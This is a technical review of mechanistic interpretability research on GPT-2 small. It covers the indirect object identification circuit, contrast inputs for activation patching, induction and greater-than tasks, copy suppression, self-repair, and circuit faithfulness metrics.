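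The two studies define a correct answer differently. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name's logit was higher than the subject's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write its most likely continuation and required the first word to be the right name. If the model writes "the", their audit records a failure even when "Mary" has a much higher logit than "John". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) still uses the pairwise rule, and *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference as its behavioural measure.

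The best evidence on how much the scoring rule matters comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), which scored GPT-2 small both ways on the same sentences. The correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one in about 99% of them, but it was the model's top prediction in only about 91%. The two figures can differ because, as the paper points out, a third token can have a higher logit than either name.

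The phrase "the keys" accounts for most of the audit's shortfall of about 20 points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys". On the other seven objects it failed on 19 of 255, an accuracy of 92.5%. That is close to the 91% in the 2024 paper, so the scoring rule could explain the whole shortfall for ordinary objects. The comparison is rough because the audit used its own set of 29 names and four sentence forms.

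The keys effect is stable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of prompts with different random seeds, and the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93% in every set. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the headline figure is the lowest of the five. They say their objects came from the lists of Wang and colleagues, but "the keys" doesn't fit those templates, which introduce the object with "a".

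The scoring rule may well explain the keys failures too. "The keys to the" is a very common phrase in English, so after "John gave the keys to" a model could easily rank "the" above any name. The audit would then record a failure, while the logit difference might look normal. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which words the model produced instead of the right name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then looked inside the model for the cause of the failures. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of its 24,576 features, the one that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys". They first thought this feature disrupted the computation and made the model choose the wrong name, but when they removed it, accuracy on the keys prompts fell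 from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. In four of the five sets of prompts, a different feature separated failures from successes best. A simple classifier also predicted failure just as well from the raw activations as from the 100 best features.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi concluded that the feature accompanies the failures but has not been shown to cause them. They left open whether several features together, or an earlier layer, might be responsible. If GPT-2 small was writing "the", its choice between the two names may never have gone wrong, leaving no such disruption to find. They released the model's predictions with their code, so readers can check what it wrote on those 42 prompts. Comparing the two names' logits on the same prompts would show whether the model still gave the correct name the higher logit.

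## Contrast inputs and the algorithms they could tell apart

GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of the test sentences, but that score doesn't show which information in a sentence produces the preference. To find out, researchers compare the sentence with another that lacks some of that information. All three behaviours have a standard comparison:

| Task | Original | Contrast | What stays | What changes |
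|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to | Grammar, word positions, the need for a name | The names, the repetition, the single right answer |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Noun, century, wording | Last two digits of the start year |
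| Induction | Second pass through a string of random tokens | First pass through the same string | The tokens and their order | Whether there is an earlier copy to draw on |

A test that takes replacement activations from a contrast input can detect only the components that respond to what changed.

### Three names instead of two

Wang and colleagues made their contrast prompts by filling the usual 15 templates with three unrelated names, and called the result the ABC distribution. For knockouts, they averaged only over ABC sentences from the same template, because a given word position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

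An ABC sentence still calls for a name at the end. A head that only makes names in general more likely should do much the same in both runs, so patching it changes little. The test therefore measures what makes the answer Mary instead of John, given that some name comes next. In 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* still used ABC prompts as the contrast for all six of its task variants, including one with passive sentences.

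But ABC prompts change several things at once. If Mary's lead shrinks after a patch, the lost information could be Mary's name, her position in the sentence or the fact that John occurs twice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists narrower contrasts that separate these. Suppose the original prompt is "John and Mary … John gave". Changing the ending to "Mary gave" makes John the right answer, so the answer's name and position both change. Both versions contain a repeated name, so patching between them won't reveal a component that only detects that some name occurs twice. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses this kind of pair. "Mary and John … Mary gave" also makes John the answer but keeps the answer in second place, so only its name changes. "John and Mary … Alice gave" removes the repetition and keeps the first two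 names.

Wang and colleagues also built narrower contrasts. A model that suppresses the repeated name might be using the name itself, "John", or the position where "John" first appeared. Both methods produce the same output, so no score on the ordinary task can distinguish them. One set of inputs swaps the first two names, which changes the position but keeps the repeated name. Another puts random names in the same pattern, which changes the name but keeps the position. Patching from each set in turn shows how much each kind of information matters.

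### Why the war starts in 1701

Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of every start year with 01, the lowest ending that the tokenizer handles properly. After "1701", any ending above 01 is a valid answer. A component that normally supports endings above 32 will therefore support endings above 01 when it gets its input from the contrast prompt. The 31 endings from 02 to 32 are wrong for the original sentence.

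A random start year would have been a worse choice. With 1760 as the contrast for 1732, the patched component would support years above 60, all of which are still correct, so the probability difference might not fall at all. With 01, the error is always towards years that are too early, but its size varies. The change makes 97 more years look valid for a war that began in 1798, but only one more for a war that began in 1702, so the 1702 prompt hardly tests anything.

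Comparing runs with start years 1732 and 1701 can expose a component that depends on the start year. A component that favours late years regardless of the start year will produce the same output in both runs, so patching it will have no effect. But the contrast can't distinguish a numerical comparison from a stored list of end years for each start year, since either would give different results for the two start years.

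The 01 prompts also weaken attention to the start year in the heads that carry it to END. Ideally, the contrast would change which year these heads carry without changing how strongly they attend to it. When Hanna and colleagues gave 01 inputs to the heads' queries and keys, which control attention, performance fell by 15% relative to the circuit they were testing. So some of the damage from an 01 patch comes from weaker attention rather than the wrong year, though probably the smaller part, because giving 01 inputs to the values, which carry the content, disrupted the circuit's performance entirely.

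### Five rules for one answer

The prompts can also test candidate algorithms without access to the model's internals. The table below lists five rules for choosing the indirect object and the answer each gives on four kinds of prompt. The column headings list the names in order of appearance. The doubled-name prompt follows a pattern Wang and colleagues used, as in "John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to".

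| Rule | ABBA: Mary, John, John | BABA: John, Mary, John | ABC: Alice, Tom, Kate | Doubled: John, Mary, Mary, John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name that isn't the last clause's subject | Mary | Mary | Alice or Tom | Mary |
| The name that occurs once | Mary | Mary | Any of the three | None |
| Suppress the most frequent name | Mary | Mary | No preference | No preference |
| The first name mentioned | Mary | **John** | Alice | **John** |
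| Any name but the most recent | Mary | Mary | Alice or Tom | Mary |

On ABBA sentences alone, all five rules score 100%. Adding BABA sentences rules out "the first name mentioned", which scores only 50% on an even mix. The other four rules still give the right answer every time, so the 99.3% supports them all equally. These four include both rules that Wang and colleagues state in their paper, one about the last clause's subject and one about striking out repeated names.

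The ABC prompts could have helped distinguish these algorithms. If GPT-2 small avoids the last clause's subject or the most recent name, it should give Kate a lower score than Alice and Tom. If it favours names that occur once, Kate should score as high as the others. But Wang and colleagues used these prompts only to supply activations and didn't report which of the three names the model scores highest.

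On the doubled-name prompts, two of the four surviving rules still give Mary, and the two that depend on counting names give no answer. Wang and colleagues wrote these prompts after they had found the circuit, and GPT-2 small made far more errors on them than on ordinary sentences. Those errors are evidence that the model doesn't simply avoid the last subject or the last name.

Two pairs of algorithms still give the same answers on these prompts, but other sentences could separate them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John, after thanking Mary, gave a drink to", the giver is John but the most recent name is Mary, so avoiding the subject gives Mary and avoiding the most recent name gives John. A passage that mentions John three times and Mary twice could separate the two counting rules. Suppressing the most frequent name would give Mary, but choosing the name that occurs only once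 would give no answer, since both names are repeated.

### Random tokens and the definition of an induction head

A model might predict repeated text from its meaning or from memorised phrases rather than by induction. For example, it might finish "The cat sat on the" with "mat" because the phrase is common, without using an earlier copy in the text. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

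Take a string of $n$ random tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ followed by an exact copy of itself, so that $t_i$ occurs at positions $i$ and $n+i$. An induction head must do two things at position $n+i$:

1. *Prefix matching*: it attends to position $i+1$, the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token.
2. *Copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is $t_{i+1}$.

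The two conditions test separate jobs. A head that finds the right place but writes nothing useful about the token there fails the definition, and so does one that copies well from the wrong place. Wang and colleagues scored prefix matching in GPT-2 small on strings of 100 tokens as the average attention to the right position:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{\,n+i,\;i+1}$$

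Here $A_{\,n+i,\;i+1}$ is the share of attention that the head at position $n+i$ gives to position $i+1$. In these strings the correct position is always 99 places back. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token attends 100 places back, so the same strings can distinguish it from a head that attends to the token after that copy.

When the tokens are random, knowledge of English doesn't help a model predict them. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the best possible average loss on the first pass is $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats. On the second pass, a model that followed the induction rule perfectly could bring the loss close to zero. A memorised table of common word pairs wouldn't help on either pass, because the string contains only about a hundred pairs, chosen at random from about 2.5 billion.

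Some rules still get the same score on this test. If every string has 100 tokens, a head that always attends 99 places back, without matching anything, gets a perfect induction score. Strings of varying length would distinguish it from a head that matches tokens, and so would ordinary text, where names recur at irregular distances. With a single repetition, the test also can't distinguish copying what followed the most recent occurrence from copying what followed the first one. It also doesn't show how much of the preceding text a head matches. About nine in ten random strings of 100 tokens contain no accidental repeats, so matching one token usually picks out the same position as matching three. Both fit the definition of induction, which accepts a match on the current token, on recent tokens or on both.

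### The average that kept the clue

A contrast can also fail by leaving in the information it was supposed to remove. For example, in Wang and colleagues' early knockouts, averages over ordinary sentences made the heads that detect the repeated name look unimportant, although the proposed circuit depended on them.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of what such a head might write at the second "John":

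$$\text{output} = c + r\,d + v_{\text{name}}$$

The vector $c$ is a constant background, $v_{\text{name}}$ depends on which name is there, and $d$ signals that the name has occurred before. The number $r$ is 1 if the name is a repeat and 0 if it isn't. In every ordinary sentence $r = 1$, so averaging gives $c + d + \bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average over names. The average no longer shows which name was repeated, but it still contains all of $d$, so later heads that relied on $d$ received it as usual even though this head had supposedly been disabled.

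No name repeats in ABC sentences, so $r = 0$ and the average is $c + \bar v$. Replacing the head's output with this average removes the signal, so all the knockouts in the published paper use ABC averages.

The earlier finding that the duplicate-detecting heads hardly mattered was a product of the averaging. Trusting it could have led to the wrong algorithm, because ruling out repeated names requires detecting repetition, whereas avoiding the most recent name doesn't. The finding would therefore have counted against the first rule and in favour of the second. The behavioural results couldn't have corrected the mistake, because both rules fit the ordinary sentences perfectly.

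### How far the contrast decides the circuit

If one choice of average can make a whole class of heads look unimportant, perhaps researchers partly choose the circuit when they choose the contrast. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make this explicit by writing a component's importance as a function of two inputs. Leaving out the averaging, it is

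$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the task score, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the contrast and $M_e$ the output of component $e$. The contrast appears in the definition, so the importance of head 9.6, say, isn't a fixed property of the head. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings of the search at once, including the type of replacement activation, they got many different circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small.

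Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already shown that the choice of contrast sentence can greatly change which heads are found for indirect object identification. They ran GPT-2 small on a contrast sentence, restored one head's output from the original sentence and measured how far the logit difference recovered. When the contrast replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output, but three of the four heads that steer those copying heads. When it instead replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the second "John", they found all three copying heads and none of the steering heads.

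The two results are consistent. In the second version, the contrast sentence doesn't contain Mary, so steering a copying head to the right position only makes it copy the wrong name. Only a head that carries "Mary" itself can restore the answer. In the first version, both names are present, and restoring a steering head can redirect several copying heads at once. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several contrasts for this reason.

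Zhang and Nanda are more critical of contrasts that aren't real text. Some researchers add random noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents it, instead of replacing the token. On greater-than, replacing the year with 01 picked out four heads that Hanna and colleagues had also found. Adding noise to the year gave erratic results that shared few heads with the others. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike any in its training data.

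The choice also affects how well a finished circuit scores. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they knocked out everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. The score was lower when they took replacement activations from single ABC sentences instead of an average. It was higher, with a median well above 100%, when they disabled individual connections instead of whole heads. It also rose with the number of ABC sentences in the average. Some methods gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

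Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of disabling components partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled directly into the weights. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it belongs in the circuit, but replacing its activation with one from another input implies that it doesn't, because positions are the same in every input and so nothing changes. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that matched the way the methods disabled components.

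The objection is correct that "the circuit for indirect object identification" is an incomplete description unless it also specifies the prompts, the contrast and the score. But this doesn't make circuits arbitrary. The compiled model shows that the answer can be exact once those choices are fixed, and Zhang and Nanda found different parts of one mechanism with their two contrasts, not two incompatible mechanisms. The greater danger is in negative results, because a head that doesn't appear under one contrast may be essential under another, as the duplicate-detecting heads were.

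Two 2026 papers find the same sensitivity in other tasks and models, but interpret it differently. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B fixed and varied only the contrast. In one task, the circuits found before and after a switch to unrelated web text shared just 7% of their connections, yet steering the model with either had similar effects. In a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the search failed completely when the contrasts lacked the multiple-choice format. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) varied the sentence template instead. It found almost no overlap between two groups of circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and concluded that the model really uses different circuits for different templates.

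Two studies of repetition suggest that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for the components that detect repeats in ESM-3, a model trained on proteins. The circuits shared a core, and the choice of contrast affected their size more than their mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied literal copying, where a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using tokens of different frequencies, and got different connections each time, even when they repeated the search on tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

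Makou and colleagues conclude that a different list of connections isn't enough to show a different algorithm. This is especially reassuring for induction, since their task is nearly the same as the repeated random string. But they varied the tokens and not the contrast. They also compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences at particular token positions or inside a component.

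## Indirect object identification: what internal tests confirmed and what they added

For the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They claim that GPT-2 small carries out these steps with 26 of its 144 heads. Each head does its work at one position in the sentence, so the circuit covers only 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a position. The heads fall into seven classes:

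| Class | Heads | Position | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after S1 | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Find the earlier "John" and pass on where it is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | The same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
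| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Copy the answer when the name movers are missing |

Information flows roughly from the top of this table to the bottom. Wang and colleagues found the heads in the opposite direction, starting at the output and, at each stage, looking for earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found.

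### The three steps, traced backwards

The search began with step 3. Path patching from the three-name sentences showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 directly contribute most of Mary's lead. Some heads at END were bound to contribute, so this result alone is not evidence of copying. But the three heads' attention to "Mary" averages 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

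Wang and colleagues tested this with a *copy score*. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, computed what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test could have failed if the heads had attended to Mary but written something for a later layer to decode, or if they had lowered John's logit, which would have produced the same logit difference.

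Step 2 raises the question of why the name movers attend to Mary and not to the first John. A transformer's activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position. Both names come before the repetition, so the activations at either name can't show which one will occur again. If the name movers use the repetition to choose between them, that information must reach them through their queries at END. Path patching into those queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first John and less to Mary.

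Patching the queries showed that GPT-2 small "removes" John by moving attention away from him before copying any name. If the name movers had instead attended equally to both names and copied both, with other heads then subtracting John from the output, the patch would have had little effect.

Something similar may happen in other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that contributes most to the choice of name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In all three, that head attends strongly from END to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads do the same, with an average of 0.51. Attention alone doesn't show whether the heads in the other models redirect later heads or lower the repeated name's logit directly.

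Step 1 depends on what the S-inhibition heads pick up at S2. If they pick up only the name "John", the model could be excluding the subject of the last clause without detecting that the name occurs twice. If they pick up where John occurred before, an earlier computation at S2 must have matched the name to the earlier text. The model's outputs on ordinary sentences couldn't show whether its rule was to exclude the last clause's subject or to exclude the repeated name.

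Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads' input to four main heads at S2. Two duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it. They then replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had first appeared in the other slot. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop produced by the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. If the model only avoided the latest subject, changing the earlier position should have had almost no effect. This is the best internal evidence that GPT-2 small detects the repetition.

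This evidence gives weaker support to step 1 as written. Wang and colleagues found no heads that list the names. On strings of random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, so they respond to repeated tokens of any kind. Head 0.10 did not stand out on that test because it mostly attends to the current token, but on ordinary web text it attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name. The team did not have time for an analysis of the weights that could have shown whether the duplicate token heads copy positions.

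### Position counts for more than the name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John using either his name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the *token signal* and the *position signal*. To measure them separately, they used activation patching, replacing the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from an altered sentence.

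Besides using random names and swapping the first two names, Wang and colleagues exchanged the roles of subject and indirect object. Combining these changes gives six datasets, in which the token signal is original, random or inverted and the position signal is original or inverted. In the table below, the original sentence has the pattern "Mary and John … John", and a positive logit difference means the model still gives Mary a higher logit than John. The last two columns compare the results with the formula the team fitted to them.

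| Position signal | Token signal | Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Logit difference | Formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Mary and John … John | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 |
| Original | Random | Alice and Tom … Tom | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 |
| Original | Inverted | John and Mary … Mary | 1.77 | 1.32 | +0.45 |
| Inverted | Original | John and Mary … John | −0.99 | −1.32 | +0.33 |
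| Inverted | Random | Tom and Alice … Tom | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 |
| Inverted | Inverted | Mary and John … Mary | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 |

Inverting the name alone halves Mary's lead. Inverting the position alone makes the model prefer John, even though the heads are still passing on the correct name to avoid. The formula is

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

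where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for random names. Position therefore has about 2.3 times the weight of the name.

The formula predicts the order of the six results correctly, but every result is higher than predicted. The average gap is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). Because the errors all have the same sign, the formula may be missing a constant, and adding 0.28 to it reduces the largest error from 0.45 to 0.17. The gap may arise because all the other heads are still processing the original sentence and give Mary a small advantage. The two effects roughly add up, but the experiment has only two settings for position, so we can't tell from it whether half a position signal would have half the effect.

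Nothing in the published behaviour suggested the position signal, and both rules that Wang and colleagues stated are about names. The signal also changes the description of the algorithm, because the name movers mostly avoid a position and only secondarily avoid a name.

It was less clear what "position" means here. Putting a longer passage before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal isn't a count from the start of the text. Wang and colleagues expected it to be the distance between the two Johns. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the attention layers' outputs into simpler features and reached a different answer. Some of these features appeared to fire on a repeated name according to whether it had first occurred before or after "and".

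To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from prompts that differed in almost everything except which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. All 15 of the original templates join the first two names with "and", so the main dataset could not have revealed the dependence. If this reading is right, GPT-2 small may be doing something closer to "find which name in the pair is repeated and answer with the other". That rule would not clearly specify an answer for sentences that don't introduce the names as a pair.

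### Induction heads as pointers

An induction head given "Mary and John went to the store, John" would normally attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and make it more likely to come next. The induction heads in this circuit also attend to "went", but the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues describe this as a pointer, because the heads pass on the location of information instead of the information itself.

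The previous token heads make the match possible by recording at "went" that "John" came just before. The team tested this by patching into the induction heads' keys at that word, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects. These are also the two heads in GPT-2 small that attend most consistently to the previous token on random strings. The same strings showed that induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 do ordinary induction outside this task. Both were among the five heads with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that did most to promote the correct next token. The other two induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, attend more diffusely, and the team calls them "fuzzy" induction heads.

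The circuit depends heavily on both the induction heads and the duplicate token heads, even though the duplicate token heads find the first John more directly. With everything outside the circuit disabled, knocking out all four induction heads lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 0.97, and knocking out all three duplicate token heads lowered it to 0.60.

Nothing in the model's outputs on this task indicated that induction heads were involved. Their involvement also shows that a component's usual job may not be its job in a particular task. A researcher who found heads 5.5 and 6.9 and assumed that they were predicting the next word would have misread what they contribute to the choice of Mary. Wang and colleagues did not work out how later heads read the pointer.

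### Heads that push against the right answer

In the first round of path patching, Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, whose replacement increased Mary's lead. These heads attend to names much as the name movers do but write the opposite. With the sign of their output reversed, they had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. A model's task score can't reveal such heads because it measures only the net effect of everything pushing for and against Mary. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident wrong predictions heavily.

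In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what head 10.7 does on text of all kinds. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In general, when the model is about to repeat a token from the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers predict a name from the context, so 10.7 suppresses it even though it is the right answer.

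Their evidence came partly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes 10.7 lower that same token among the ten it lowers most. They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They stripped the head of everything except its suppression of tokens that the model already predicted strongly, and compared this with removing its direct effect altogether:

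$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Each $D$ is the average divergence (a measure of how different two sets of predictions are) from the intact model's predictions over a large sample of web text. The result is unusually broad for a claim about a single head because it covers ordinary text rather than one task. It doesn't predict when the head will act or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues also found that two of the three heads in GPT-2 medium that push hardest against the right name show the same pattern in their weights.

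It is still unclear why such heads form. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the idea that such heads hedge, but McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models trained to sort lists. In those models, the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, so it is harder to argue that the suppressing head's purpose is to correct the copying head's mistakes.

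### Why removing the name movers barely matters

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if those three heads write the answer. Other heads had changed their output. The negative heads lowered the logit for Mary less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it slightly. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors.

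The team called eight of these heads *backup name movers*. They were the heads outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the knockout, a cut-off the team acknowledges is arbitrary. Before the knockout, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to Mary and the first John, head 11.2 attended more to the first John, and head 9.7 attended to the second.

At least two of the eight heads can't literally be taking over for the disabled name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so disabling the name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Their effect on the logits can change only because the model rescales the whole residual stream before producing its output. They may just be minor contributors that met the threshold.

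Researchers now call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia. According to McDougall and colleagues, the Pythia models were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

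Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct logit with the drop in that logit when they disabled the head. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. On ordinary text the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding what the head had contributed. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling step, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream and the model then magnifies what remains. Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier heads write. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

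McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the knockout, and calculated that the negative heads account for 39% of the repair on the Mary and John task. These heads have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting Mary. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so after the knockout they attend more to Mary and copy her name. Most of the backup heads hardly respond to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit, and nobody has identified the signal they do respond to.

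Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the backups are dormant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe them as a dormant branch that becomes active. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their normal outputs during the knockout, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the increase in the backups' output had helped preserve it.

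Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing wakes up at all. They paired each sentence with a version in which the two names change places, and set the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 to various points between their values on the two versions. They call the setting $\lambda$. It is 1 for the normal output, 0 halfway and −1 for the output from the other version. For each later head $r$ they then measured how much it supported the right answer and fitted a straight line:

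$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed a line with a steady negative slope $\gamma_r$. These heads always respond to the name movers, supporting the answer more as the name movers' signal weakens. A dormant backup should do nothing until that signal has largely gone, and then switch on.

The evidence is strong for 10.7, whose slope of −0.89 is seven times the next largest, but much weaker for the backup heads. Their slopes range from −0.13 to almost zero, and two of the heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the normal setting, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and a head in layer 8, which the intervention can't reach, began to pass it.

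Gong and colleagues' own figures are nevertheless more consistent with a gradual response than with a switch. The eight heads together contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their contribution grew as more were removed. The dispute is partly about the word "dormant". Ahmad and colleagues tested only two tasks, so it remains unsettled whether one mechanism explains self-repair in general.

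### How much the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues judged the finished circuit by three criteria. One was *faithfulness*, or how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's score. The circuit kept 87% of that score, a shortfall of 0.46.

This number is weak evidence about whether the circuit is complete. The team also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative heads, the backups or the fuzzy heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's score. Leaving out heads that push in opposite directions can leave the total almost unchanged, so a circuit can look more faithful because it omits things the model does.

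*Completeness* is more demanding. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then knocking out the same heads in both should leave them with similar scores. For a set of heads $K$, the incompleteness score is

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up each set one head at a time, found gaps as large as 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original score, which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. The sets that caused the trouble mixed several classes (one contained 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and the team couldn't say what they had in common. For some combinations of damage, then, the circuit is a very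 poor guide to what the full model will do.

*Minimality* checks for unnecessary heads. For every head, the team found a set of other heads whose removal left that head with an effect of at least 1% of the original score. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 passed narrowly, with a difference of only 0.04, and only after the other name movers and the negative heads were removed. The table of these results starts from a circuit score of 2.62, whereas 87% of 3.56 is 3.10, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

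All three criteria leave the MLPs switched on. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the other eleven has little effect, but knocking out all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so John gets the higher logit. The head-based explanation therefore relies on components that the study did not analyse.

Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later put the circuit through a stricter test using Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. In this method, researchers treat an explanation as a claim about which activations can be replaced without changing the behaviour, then replace them and check. Variengien replaced everything outside the claimed paths with activations from sentences that used the same template and random names. In the first version, the MLPs could still carry information along every path in the circuit,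 and the logit difference averaged 1.85, or 50% of the original. Apart from the inputs that feed the heads, the second version preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the average fell to 0.83, or 22%.

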